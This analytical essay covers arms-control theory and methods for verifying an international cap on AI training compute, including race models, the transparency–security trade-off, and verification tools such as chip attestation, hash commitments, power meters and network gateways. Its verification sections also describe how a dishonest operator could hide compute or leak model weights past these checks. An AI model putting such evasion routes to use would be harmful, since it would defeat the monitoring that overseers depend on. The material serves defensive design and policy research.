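Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build a bomb but only nine have done so, which the treaty and alliances with nuclear powers both help to explain. Many states objected to a permanent division between those allowed the weapons and everyone else, and the promise of technology helped to win them over. However, Stafford and Trager cite studies suggesting that states that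 received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

Washington might license more advanced AI chips to Chinese data centres that accepted monitoring. China would get computing power, and the United States would get information and a benefit it could withhold. But China could keep using chips already delivered if the deal collapsed, and the American restrictions of November moved in the opposite direction. It would be even harder to get China to accept the full bargain in the model, because the follower must leave the breakthrough to the leader. China's five-year plan to seize the commanding heights of technology suggests that it would refuse to do so.

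### When knowing a rival's position raises the risk

All these bargains would give each side more information about the other, and that information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

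A team gets 1 if it succeeds safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 a team does not mind losing, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, the winner's level of safety depends on what the teams know:

- If each knows only its own capability, x, then s = x / (1 + e).
- If both know both capabilities and the winner is ahead by Δ, then s = Δ / e.

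In either case s cannot exceed 1. Suppose that e = 1 and that the teams have capabilities of 2.5 and 2.4. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one feels secure enough to take every precaution, and the risk of disaster is zero. If both know how close they are, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk is 90 per cent. But if their capabilities are 1.5 and 0.2, knowing each other's capabilities lowers the risk. The stronger team takes a 25 per cent risk if it does not know its rival's capability, and no risk if it can see how far ahead it is.

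Averaged over all possible capabilities, their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| High enmity, wide range of capability (e = 1, μ = 3) | 15% | 30% |
| Lower enmity, narrow range (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will cut corners if their capabilities are close. In the second row, differences in capability are small compared with the advantage a team can gain by taking risks, so even fairly strong teams cut corners unless they can see that they are ahead. The risk would be lowest if teams did not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state in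 2013, but a verification agreement could not restore that ignorance.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but let the weaker state win by luck. If one state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead results in victory. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by cutting corners.

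Decisiveness also determines whether public information helps. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, the race is safer with both capabilities public when m is below about 6 and with both private when m is above that. In a race that depends heavily on luck, a follower that knows it is far behind has little to gain from taking risks, and the leader need not take them either. In a highly decisive race, this benefit is smaller than the danger that two close rivals will discover how close they are.

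Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical cases. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. But the launch of Sputnik revealed a close competitor and started the space race.

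These cases fit the model less well than the numbers do. Once both countries could build missiles, they competed over how many to have rather than who would be first. South Africa is offered as an example of a small, hidden gap that caused no race, but both superpowers had possessed nuclear weapons for decades when South Africa built its own.

The models suggest that information about the relative positions of the United States and China would do the most good while the path to a decisive AI system remained uncertain. The path to the atomic bomb was uncertain at first. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had fallen, and according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, American spending on safety had declined relative to spending on performance. If AI developers became similarly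 sure of what to build, proof that China was only weeks behind could lead an American laboratory to skip tests.

Neither model includes an agreement that the two sides could enforce by monitoring each other. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can obstruct the trust such an agreement needs, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future work. Stafford and Trager do include agreements, and in their model information also helps with enforcement, because a state cannot respond to cheating it never discovers. They also argue that the harm in the earlier model arises when competitors know exactly what they must do to outdo each other, which they did not think was true of AI in 2022. Their argument will be less reassuring if the remaining steps in AI development become clearer.

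Information about a rival's compliance can encourage restraint, while information about how advanced its AI is can discourage it. An American project might speed up if a test score showed China to be a month behind, but confirmation that China had started no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would give the United States a reason to slow down. Negotiators could therefore favour checks that only establish compliance. Even these would reveal something about a rival's position, because each side would learn an upper limit on the compute the other had used in any single run.

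An equal cap could also narrow the capability gap between the two states, as the follower caught up while the leader waited at the limit. If inspectors then discovered a violation, the race would resume with both states knowing they were close, which is the most dangerous combination in both models when enmity and decisiveness are high. That prospect might deter cheating by making a return to racing worth less than 1 to each side, but it would also make a false alarm more harmful.

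## The trade-off between transparency and security

Every bargain considered so far requires at least one state to let its rival see something. Access that proves a state is keeping its word can also show a rival how to attack or outbuild it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control of any kind.

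Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why states so often refuse to admit enough inspectors to make arms control work. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, although rivals could in principle have negotiated the same outcome and kept the money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat secretly, but a state can remove its rival's fear by admitting enough inspectors.

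### A state that could arm and a state that watches

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm and the other can monitor it. Suppose the United States could begin a forbidden training run and China is watching. In a real agreement each state would do both, and Coe and Vaynman find similar results in that case.

The two states share benefits worth 1 in each period, such as influence over the matters they dispute. Each period runs as follows:

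1. China either offers a division of the benefits or takes a costly action that ends the bargaining. The action could be an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. The United States chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in arming, which costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success shifts power in its favour, and China learns of it at once.
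4. If the investment has not succeeded, China may still detect the attempt at the start of the next period. The chance is τc if the United States is closed, when China has only unaided monitoring, and a higher figure, τo, if it is open.

Without a deal, the United States stays closed and tries to arm, and China either tolerates this or responds with conflict. Under a deal, the United States agrees not to arm and China offers it better terms in return. If China detects cheating, the deal ends.

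Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that China never receives a false alarm, though they accept that false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. They also assume that a newly armed state reveals its strength to gain bargaining power. A state with a decisive AI system might prefer to hide it, which would leave the rival even more dependent on early detection.

### How much detection a deal needs

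A closed deal, in which the United States admits no inspectors, is possible if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols mean:

- δ: how much a state values the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1
- λ: the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period
- τc: the chance that unaided monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- S: the surplus, meaning everything the two states save by having a deal
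- k: the cost of one period's attempt
- W: what the United States can expect once it is armed
- V: what it can expect if the deal collapses before it is armed

The left-hand side is the largest reward China could withdraw, multiplied by the chance that it has reason to do so. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming.

If δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.02, S = 1 and W − V = 5, the temptation is −0.02 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.455, and the left-hand side is 0.095 + 0.855τc. The deal holds only if τc is at least 0.36 / 0.855, or about 0.42 per period.

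Detection is far from certain. If the United States kept trying, it would succeed before China caught it about 21 per cent of the time, but it would probably lose the reward, so the attempt is not worth the risk.

The required level of detection is very sensitive to speed. If each attempt were twice as likely to succeed, with λ at 0.2 and everything else unchanged, detection would have to reach 0.97. If arming gained the United States only 2.5 instead of 5, detection of 0.14 would be enough. Coe and Vaynman similarly note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden weapons matter less to a state that already has 100. A frontier training run that takes weeks and might bring a lasting advantage combines high speed with a high gain.

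### When access undoes the deal

If China cannot monitor compliance well enough on its own, the United States can admit inspectors to raise the chance of detecting a violation. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing useful except whether the United States was complying, some level of access would make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, China would see an American violation begin and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing.

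But inspectors usually learn more than that. Let M be what China could expect from conflict if it struck, or began an arms build-up, while the United States was still open. An open deal must deter secret cheating, as a closed one must, and it must also satisfy

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the value of all present and future benefits, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left-hand side adds up what the two states could get by abandoning the deal. China would exploit its access, and the United States would shut the inspectors out and arm. The 1 is the current period's benefits, which the states share before either breaks the deal. If the left-hand side exceeds 20, no division of the benefits can keep both states in the deal.

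Suppose that W is 11 and that without a deal China can expect 13 and the United States 6, which leaves the surplus of 1 used above. The condition then holds only if M is at most about 13.5. If access raises China's prospects in a conflict from 13 to 14, China will do better by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The United States can foresee this and will refuse access.

The next table assumes that unaided monitoring detects 20 per cent of attempts per period and that access improves China's prospects in a conflict by as much as it worsens those of the United States. The detection rate needed rises slightly as access becomes more revealing, because a stronger China would demand more from the deal, leaving a smaller reward for American compliance.

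| China's gain in a conflict for each extra 0.1 of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection the deal can survive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | No limit | Deal possible |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.72 | Deal possible between these levels |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.37 | No deal |

In the last row, any inspections intrusive enough to satisfy China are too dangerous for the United States. This can happen even if the United States has no wish to cheat and China has no wish to attack, because neither can commit to keeping those intentions once the other is exposed.

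### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, chosen because they involve different weapons, states and eras. In each, they examine what officials believed about unaided monitoring and the dangers of inspection. The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes the cases important. But the figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused, and three selected periods are not enough to establish how often the trade-off is decisive.

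After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors tried to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but the United States could not tell. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, and outsiders discovered it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

Meanwhile, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to enter the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam also lived in the palaces, and the Office ran his bodyguard. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and captured tapes record Saddam and his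 officials discussing the danger to the regime.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had weapons. The model leaves out this kind of mistake because it assumes both sides know how much granting access would endanger the inspected state. The mistake made an agreement even less likely, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the danger to the regime was Iraq's only reason for resisting inspections. This seems too strong, because they also report that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. A government with that plan had a reason to avoid permanent inspectors even if none of them was a spy. In their model, a large enough reward could have outweighed that reason, but it is hard to know whether Saddam would have accepted one.

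Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one. The naval treaties therefore needed no inspections. Armies and air forces were much harder to watch, since conscripts could quickly become soldiers and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production.

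Inspections could have solved this problem. Allied supervisors had monitored Germany closely after 1918, and both Britain and France thought the system had worked. But Britain refused to accept inspectors on its own territory because they would have seen how few weapons it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much from inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

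The powers could also have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Any vehicle would then have been a violation, and spies could have found it without help, but the economic cost made such a ban unrealistic. A ban on all large AI data centres would have a similar advantage and a similar cost.

During the Cold War, the superpowers made arms-control agreements when satellites could check compliance without inspectors or when both sides came to regard inspections as fairly safe. A 1951 CIA report advised limiting inspections to protect American secrets, although it also described them as the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the two sides agreed to a similar limit in 1972, after satellites had improved. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did need inspectors. It became possible after negotiators replaced "anytime,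 anywhere" inspections with narrower measures, including a sensor at a factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

These cases fit the theory, but some also fit other explanations. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes the change between 1964 and 1972 mainly to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. A state can therefore become easier to monitor even if its rival's satellites don't improve.

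### Domestic politics and belief in superiority

Other scholars blame domestic politics for the scarcity of agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult because the trade-off is usually severe. Hawks in one country demand intrusive monitoring, the other country finds it too dangerous, and the hawks reject any agreement with weaker monitoring. If inspections were safe, each government could offer enough of them to satisfy the other's hawks.

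This reply works against critics who sincerely want better verification, but not against those who would oppose any agreement. The dispute over anti-satellite weapons suggested that some officials cite poor verification when they object to the limit itself, and safer inspections would not win them over. Domestic politics also mattered more to the 1987 treaty than the reply implies. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because the inspections had become narrower, but also because they no longer believed their generals about the danger. They had decided that the generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than military secrets.

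A second rival explanation is that states refuse limits because they believe they can stay superior. Coe and Vaynman answer that such a state should still welcome a deal that preserved its superiority and saved it the cost of racing.

That argument is persuasive for an arms race in which both sides spend heavily and end up roughly where they began, but less so for a leader that expects to win the AI race outright. The model assumes that conflict or a race always destroys value, so there is always a surplus to share. If American leaders expected superintelligence to bring permanent dominance, China might have nothing of equal value to offer them, and they could refuse even an inspection that revealed no secrets. Removing the trade-off would therefore not always produce an agreement.

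### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Most technologies have both military and civilian uses, but some are much easier to limit than others. Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to explain why. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if it is also highly integrated, their inspections reveal more about the state's other military and civilian activities.

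| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: unaided monitoring or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, which states have accepted | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

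Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But they see little there except nuclear work. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but not that the inspectors would learn about the rest of the country's defences.

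Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone". They studied 29 episodes across 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, and placed five episodes in the dead zone. The only agreement among those five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless an inspector examines its inner workings, and the same methods may serve weapons, intelligence agencies, banks and hospitals. They conclude that efforts to control military AI will face insurmountable challenges, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capability. The understanding that humans should take part in military decisions is one such rule. But a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done, which may be too late if the danger is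 loss of control.

The forecast has less evidence behind it than the historical findings. AI was not among the 24 technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that merely improve other weapons, which largely matches their description of AI. They also assumed that a treaty must separate military from civilian use. A cap on training compute would apply to both, so inspectors would have to establish the size of a training run but not its purpose.

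Daley places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a cluster is a large physical installation that uses a lot of power and depends on a few suppliers. But the same equipment can do both permitted and forbidden work, as in a biotechnology plant. A compute cap therefore makes AI more distinguishable without making it less integrated. That would make AI more like warships, except that spies could count warships from outside, while a satellite cannot measure a training run.

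Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect an acceptable balance between transparency and security for most of the agreements they studied, and think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They hold this view even though they assume that developers can spread training over many small sites and that armed forces use the same technology for secret work. But their optimism depends on equipment that could confirm compliance while revealing almost nothing else, and nobody has yet installed such equipment on the necessary scale. They are also still pessimistic about AI in mobile weapons.

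### What an AI inspector might learn

An inspector checking a cap on training compute could learn several things that the cap does not cover:

| What the inspector examines | What it shows about compliance | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and locations of chips | Whether registered chips are where they should be | Sites to bomb, sabotage or hack |
| Chip use, failures and spare capacity | Whether there was room for a hidden run | Chip shortages and other bottlenecks, and how fast the state could expand its AI work |
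| Code, logs and network traffic | Whether a run stayed below the limit | Training methods and how a laboratory organises its experiments |
| The purpose and owner of each job | Whether declared work is genuine | Which sites do military or intelligence work |

Some of these disclosures would do more harm than others. A rival can already find the largest data centres by satellite, so confirming their addresses would add little. Harack and colleagues explain that there is no trade-off when intelligence agencies already have everything an inspector might reveal. A list of the chips at smaller military sites would do more harm, because a rival could use it to plan cyberattacks as well as missile strikes.

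Disclosing its training methods would probably be the leading state's most serious loss. Chinese engineers who learned a method from an American log could use it at home without attacking anyone, and the United States could not reverse the disclosure. In the model, M would rise because China would do better in a renewed race. An American inspector in China could see which chips Chinese developers were short of, and so learn which export restrictions were hurting them most.

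Negotiators could exempt the most sensitive sites from inspection. Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. The agreement was still useful because Iran would have needed nuclear material from the monitored plants. Exempting military data centres from an AI agreement would leave a worse gap, because a military site with enough chips could complete a forbidden training run by itself.

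Coe and Vaynman also expect more open societies to find agreements easier, because outsiders already know more about them. The leading state may therefore not always have more to lose. American AI companies are private and attract constant press coverage, while China conceals more about its government and armed forces. Inspectors might learn more about the state in general in China, and more about frontier AI methods in the United States.

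### Better analysis and better spying

Improved technology lets states detect more cheating, but Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether it makes agreements easier depends on how states use it. Small satellites help because they watch from outside, so a state that signs an agreement is no more exposed to them than before. Tools that work inside a rival's territory can make agreements harder.

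She asks whether the monitored state can be sure what those tools collect, which she calls demonstrable control. A host can decide where a human inspector goes and how long the visit lasts, but cannot stop the inspector from looking at something else or remembering it. Still, everyone knows roughly what a person can see, while few outsiders know what a rival's AI system can infer from the same scene. The rival will not want to explain, because the same software may serve its armed forces.

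This problem remains even if inspectors carry only notebooks. Analysts in the inspectors' home country could use AI to combine a harmless-looking detail with satellite images, intercepted messages and company records. A host that used to know fairly well which facts to hide now has to guess what an unknown system could deduce from the facts it releases.

AI can also help a state cheat. Vaynman describes research in which stickers on a street sign made an image classifier misidentify it, and a DARPA researcher's suggestion that a similar trick could make a tank look like a delivery truck. If states expect such deception, they will ask for closer access to rule it out. Overall, Vaynman judges that AI will make agreements less likely, though its use in satellite analysis could help.

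This is a 2021 forecast rather than a finding from agreements that have used AI. Image classifiers were much weaker then, so her warnings about their odd errors may have lost some force, but better models strengthen her point about inference.

The earlier table suggests judging any new tool by how much it helps the rival in a conflict for each gain in detection. A system that doubled the chance of catching a forbidden run and revealed nothing else would make a deal easier. One that raised detection only slightly but exposed a laboratory's methods could make a workable deal impossible.

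### Restricted access and rising demands

Daley argues that in AI these problems make one another worse. A state that fears what a rival may infer restricts the data it provides. The rival is then less certain about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which renews the first state's fear of what its rival may infer.

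Suppose Washington gives Beijing only a monthly total of the computing done at a site with 100,000 chips. If inspectors cannot explain 5 per cent of it, that is enough to hide a training run that MIRI's draft treaty would ban. Critics in Beijing demand a daily record of every job. But daily records would show when the company running the site begins experiments, which ones it abandons and how often its chips fail, so Washington refuses. The refusal leaves Beijing with less evidence than it wants and gives it a new reason for suspicion.

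A rival can store the records, so Washington would have to consider what China could learn from them with the AI systems of 2030 as well as those of today. Daley adds that analysts could work out a laboratory's schedule by comparing even narrow reports with power use, hiring and scientific publications. He concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

No AI agreement has tested this yet, but something similar happened in Iraq, where the United States kept asking for more access and took each refusal as a sign of guilt. Daley proposes that monitoring systems separate proof of compliance from other information, and that states base new demands for access on tested evidence. He expects this to slow the cycle of demands and refusals but not end it.

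The 1987 missile treaty shows that governments can also reverse the cycle. The United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time, partly because it did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right, and accepted that some violations might escape notice. The risk was tolerable because both sides kept thousands of longer-range nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. The same compromise would be harder to accept for AI if a single hidden training run could give one side a decisive lead.

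## Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Confidential verification means proving a claim about compliance while revealing little else. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools for doing this could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

Nuclear experts have worked on the same problem. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but a measurement detailed enough to identify it can also reveal its design. American national laboratories developed a method in which the inspector compares the object with a "golden copy", a warhead that both sides have reason to believe is genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an instrument that would make this comparison by counting neutrons at a few chosen energies. It would never record the full spectrum, so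 the inspector would get just enough information to accept or reject the object. It would also avoid the digital electronics of earlier designs, which both sides would have had to check for tampering.

No data centre can serve as a golden copy for checking the others, because each one does different work. Suppose the United States and China have capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Chinese officials want proof that an American company trained no model above the limit on its cluster of 100,000 chips. In 90 days the chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for a forbidden run. The officials need to know that the company's records are true and complete, and that every job in them stayed below the cap. Even then, they would learn nothing about hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that a verifier who cannot find such sites monitors only the computing that a state chooses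 to show.

### Signed records from the chip

The chips themselves could produce the evidence. When a chip starts up, a built-in program checks that it is running approved software. A protected area, called a trusted execution environment, then records each job and signs the record with a secret key unique to that chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. Software adds up the operations in each job across all 100,000 chips and sends China a signed statement that no job exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

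*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists total compute among the facts a developer could prove this way without revealing its weights, data or model design. It describes Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant existing product, because the protected area is on the AI chip itself, but says that using it for governance still needs research and development. The extra computing should be small, since the chip only records work it is already doing. Security is the harder problem, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the institute's earlier doubts about existing chips.

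Engineers could instead put a separate secure processor beside each chip. It would save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version would take less than two years to design and test, after which owners could fit it to chips they already had.

### Commitments and repeated samples

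China could also have random stretches of the training repeated, but this check works only if the company cannot change its records afterwards. During training, the company therefore passes its code, its data and each saved copy of the weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and sends the strings to China as it goes along. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string or find another file that matches it. The strings, called commitments, reveal almost nothing about the files, but if the company later presented an altered file, China would see that it didn't match its string.

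When China later picks a stretch, a secure facility confirms that the company's files match the commitments before repeating the work. If a share f of the recorded work is false, the chance that k random checks will include some of it is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

To hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the company would have to misreport about a third of what its chips did, so ten checks would have a 98 per cent chance of finding some of the misreported work. If the company divided its records into 10,000 equal stretches, those checks would repeat only 0.1 per cent of the work. Under MIRI's proposed ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden run would take up only about 0.3 per cent of the cluster's capacity. China would need roughly 930 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching it, repeating more than 9 per cent of the work.

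A repeated calculation rarely matches the original exactly, because the chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest company might exploit.

Even records of real work can be incomplete, because a company can overstate how long a real job took and use the spare computing capacity for a hidden one.

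### What power meters can add

Power readings might reveal that spare capacity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well these readings work against an operator who is trying to defeat them. They derived a formula for β, the largest amount of hidden computing that a power record cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. They then measured Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100.

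In the worst case β was 1.16, so the readings could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity. A dishonest schedule designed to use the expected amount of energy could hide at least 0.41 on the same scale. The verifier could reduce β to 0.059 only under the most restrictive conditions, which included being able to repeat the declared work at an operating point it had observed.

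Measurements on A100s cannot establish that these fractions hold for the whole cluster. If they did, a β of 0.41 would leave room for about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is more than the cap allows. A β of 0.059 would leave room for about 1.8 × 10²⁵. At that rate, the company would need about 16 months to complete a run over the cap in secret, but it could break MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in less than a week.

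### A gateway on the network

A company that trains a forbidden model usually has to get data out of the data centre to benefit from it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable connecting the cluster to the outside world. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends China only the hashes. China can later pick a hash at random and require the company to send the matching traffic to a secure facility for checking.

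The company might try to smuggle data out in the timing of messages, or in the parts that normally hold random numbers. The gateway therefore evens out the timing and replaces those numbers with ones the two sides generate together by a digital coin toss. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, however much traffic there was.

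The company would have to store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement required. A chatbot that streams its answer sends each token in about 200 bytes of packaging, so a cluster sending ten million tokens a second would have to store about 16,000 terabytes of this packaging over 90 days. Cankaya and colleagues intend the system for clusters of 100,000 or more chips. They have published a design but no working device, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

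*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds a way to measure how much information could still leak. The verifier picks an output at random, and the company shows how well a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it. A better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message in the output. A model with a trillion weights fits in two terabytes. If the company produced ten million tokens a second and could hide one bit in each, it could send out that model's weights in about 19 days. If good predictions left only 0.01 bit per token unexplained, the same transfer would take about five years.

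This protects against a forbidden model escaping, which is less than China asked for. The company could still train the model and use it inside the building. If the model discovered a better training method, a few pages describing it could leak in about a second, even at the lower rate. Taps on the cables between the chips would record the calculations more directly, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe these taps separately.

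### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company would not have to hand its files to anyone. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, someone can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. The friend hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. A person who saw no difference would have to guess, with only about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. The friend is convinced but still does not know which ball is which colour.

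For a training run, the company would express the whole calculation as equations. It would then prove that it knows weights and data that satisfy those equations and match its earlier commitments.

The obstacle is the amount of computing required. Cryptographers can now prove that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced a given output at a rate of about 174 tokens a minute. For Google's Gemma 3, the rate is about 86. Checking the proof takes a few seconds at most. At 86 tokens a minute, proving 20 trillion tokens would take more than 400,000 years. Many machines could share the work, but training a model takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as using it, and frontier models are far larger than these. Methods that rely on statistical regularities in AI models have cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds, with somewhat longer proofs. Researchers have tried them on Llama-2-7B,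 which has seven billion weights, but that experiment also covered only the use of a model, not its training.

A valid proof can also mislead if negotiators choose the wrong statement to prove. Cryptographers have shown that a cheat can get a model certified as over 99 per cent accurate on an auditor's test data even though it scores below 30 per cent on fresh examples of the same kind. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that depend on something outside the calculation, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. For these claims, there are theoretical limits on how short a check can be, even without secrecy. The number of chips in a building is also an outside fact, so someone has to count them in person.

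### A shared facility and managed access

Until such proofs become practical, a machine that both states trust has to read the company's files. The two states could build a small data centre, guard it together and let nothing leave except an agreed verdict. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, outlines a system of this kind that owners could add to existing data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the facility would repeat each calculation on several machines and compare the answers.

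Each state could supply its own machine. If the two machines gave different results for a calculation of a trillion steps, a referee would compare their results at the halfway point to find which half contained the first difference, then repeat the process on that half. After about 40 comparisons, the referee would have found the first step where the results differed and could check that step alone. This would expose a false answer as long as one machine computed correctly. However, the Chinese machine would by then have processed American weights, so it could not leave the building unless the Americans were certain that its memory was empty.

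Human inspectors would still have to check the cluster itself. Under managed access, the host lets them in but controls what they see. They could make the usual checks of chips, cables and seals while the company switched off its screens and covered equipment unrelated to the cap. This needs no extra computing, and inspectors can do it at large sites now. But the company could hide a violation under a cover, so the two sides need a rule for what happens when an inspector asks to look there.

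Each method leaves the two sides with something to trust and gives the verifier some information beyond the claim:

| Method | What the two sides must trust | What else the verifier could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Signed chip records | The chip's design, manufacture and secret key | Number of chips reporting |
| Commitments and repeated samples | The facility that repeats the work | How often the company saves its weights |
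| Power meters | The meters, and the estimate of how much power the work needs | When the cluster is busy |
| Network gateway | The guards who watch for other ways out | Roughly how much traffic there is |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The link between the equations and the real chips | Perhaps the size of the calculation |
| Shared facility | The guards, and the erasure of memory | How often checks fail |
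| Managed access | The host's account of what it has covered | Anything the inspectors notice and remember |

### Filterability

Daley proposes "filterability", which requires monitoring systems to keep proof of compliance separate from other information and to let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and passed on. Before a system is used, technical experts would specify what it could reveal to a particular kind of adversary. They would also test what leaks when the adversary asks many questions or combines the answers with other data.

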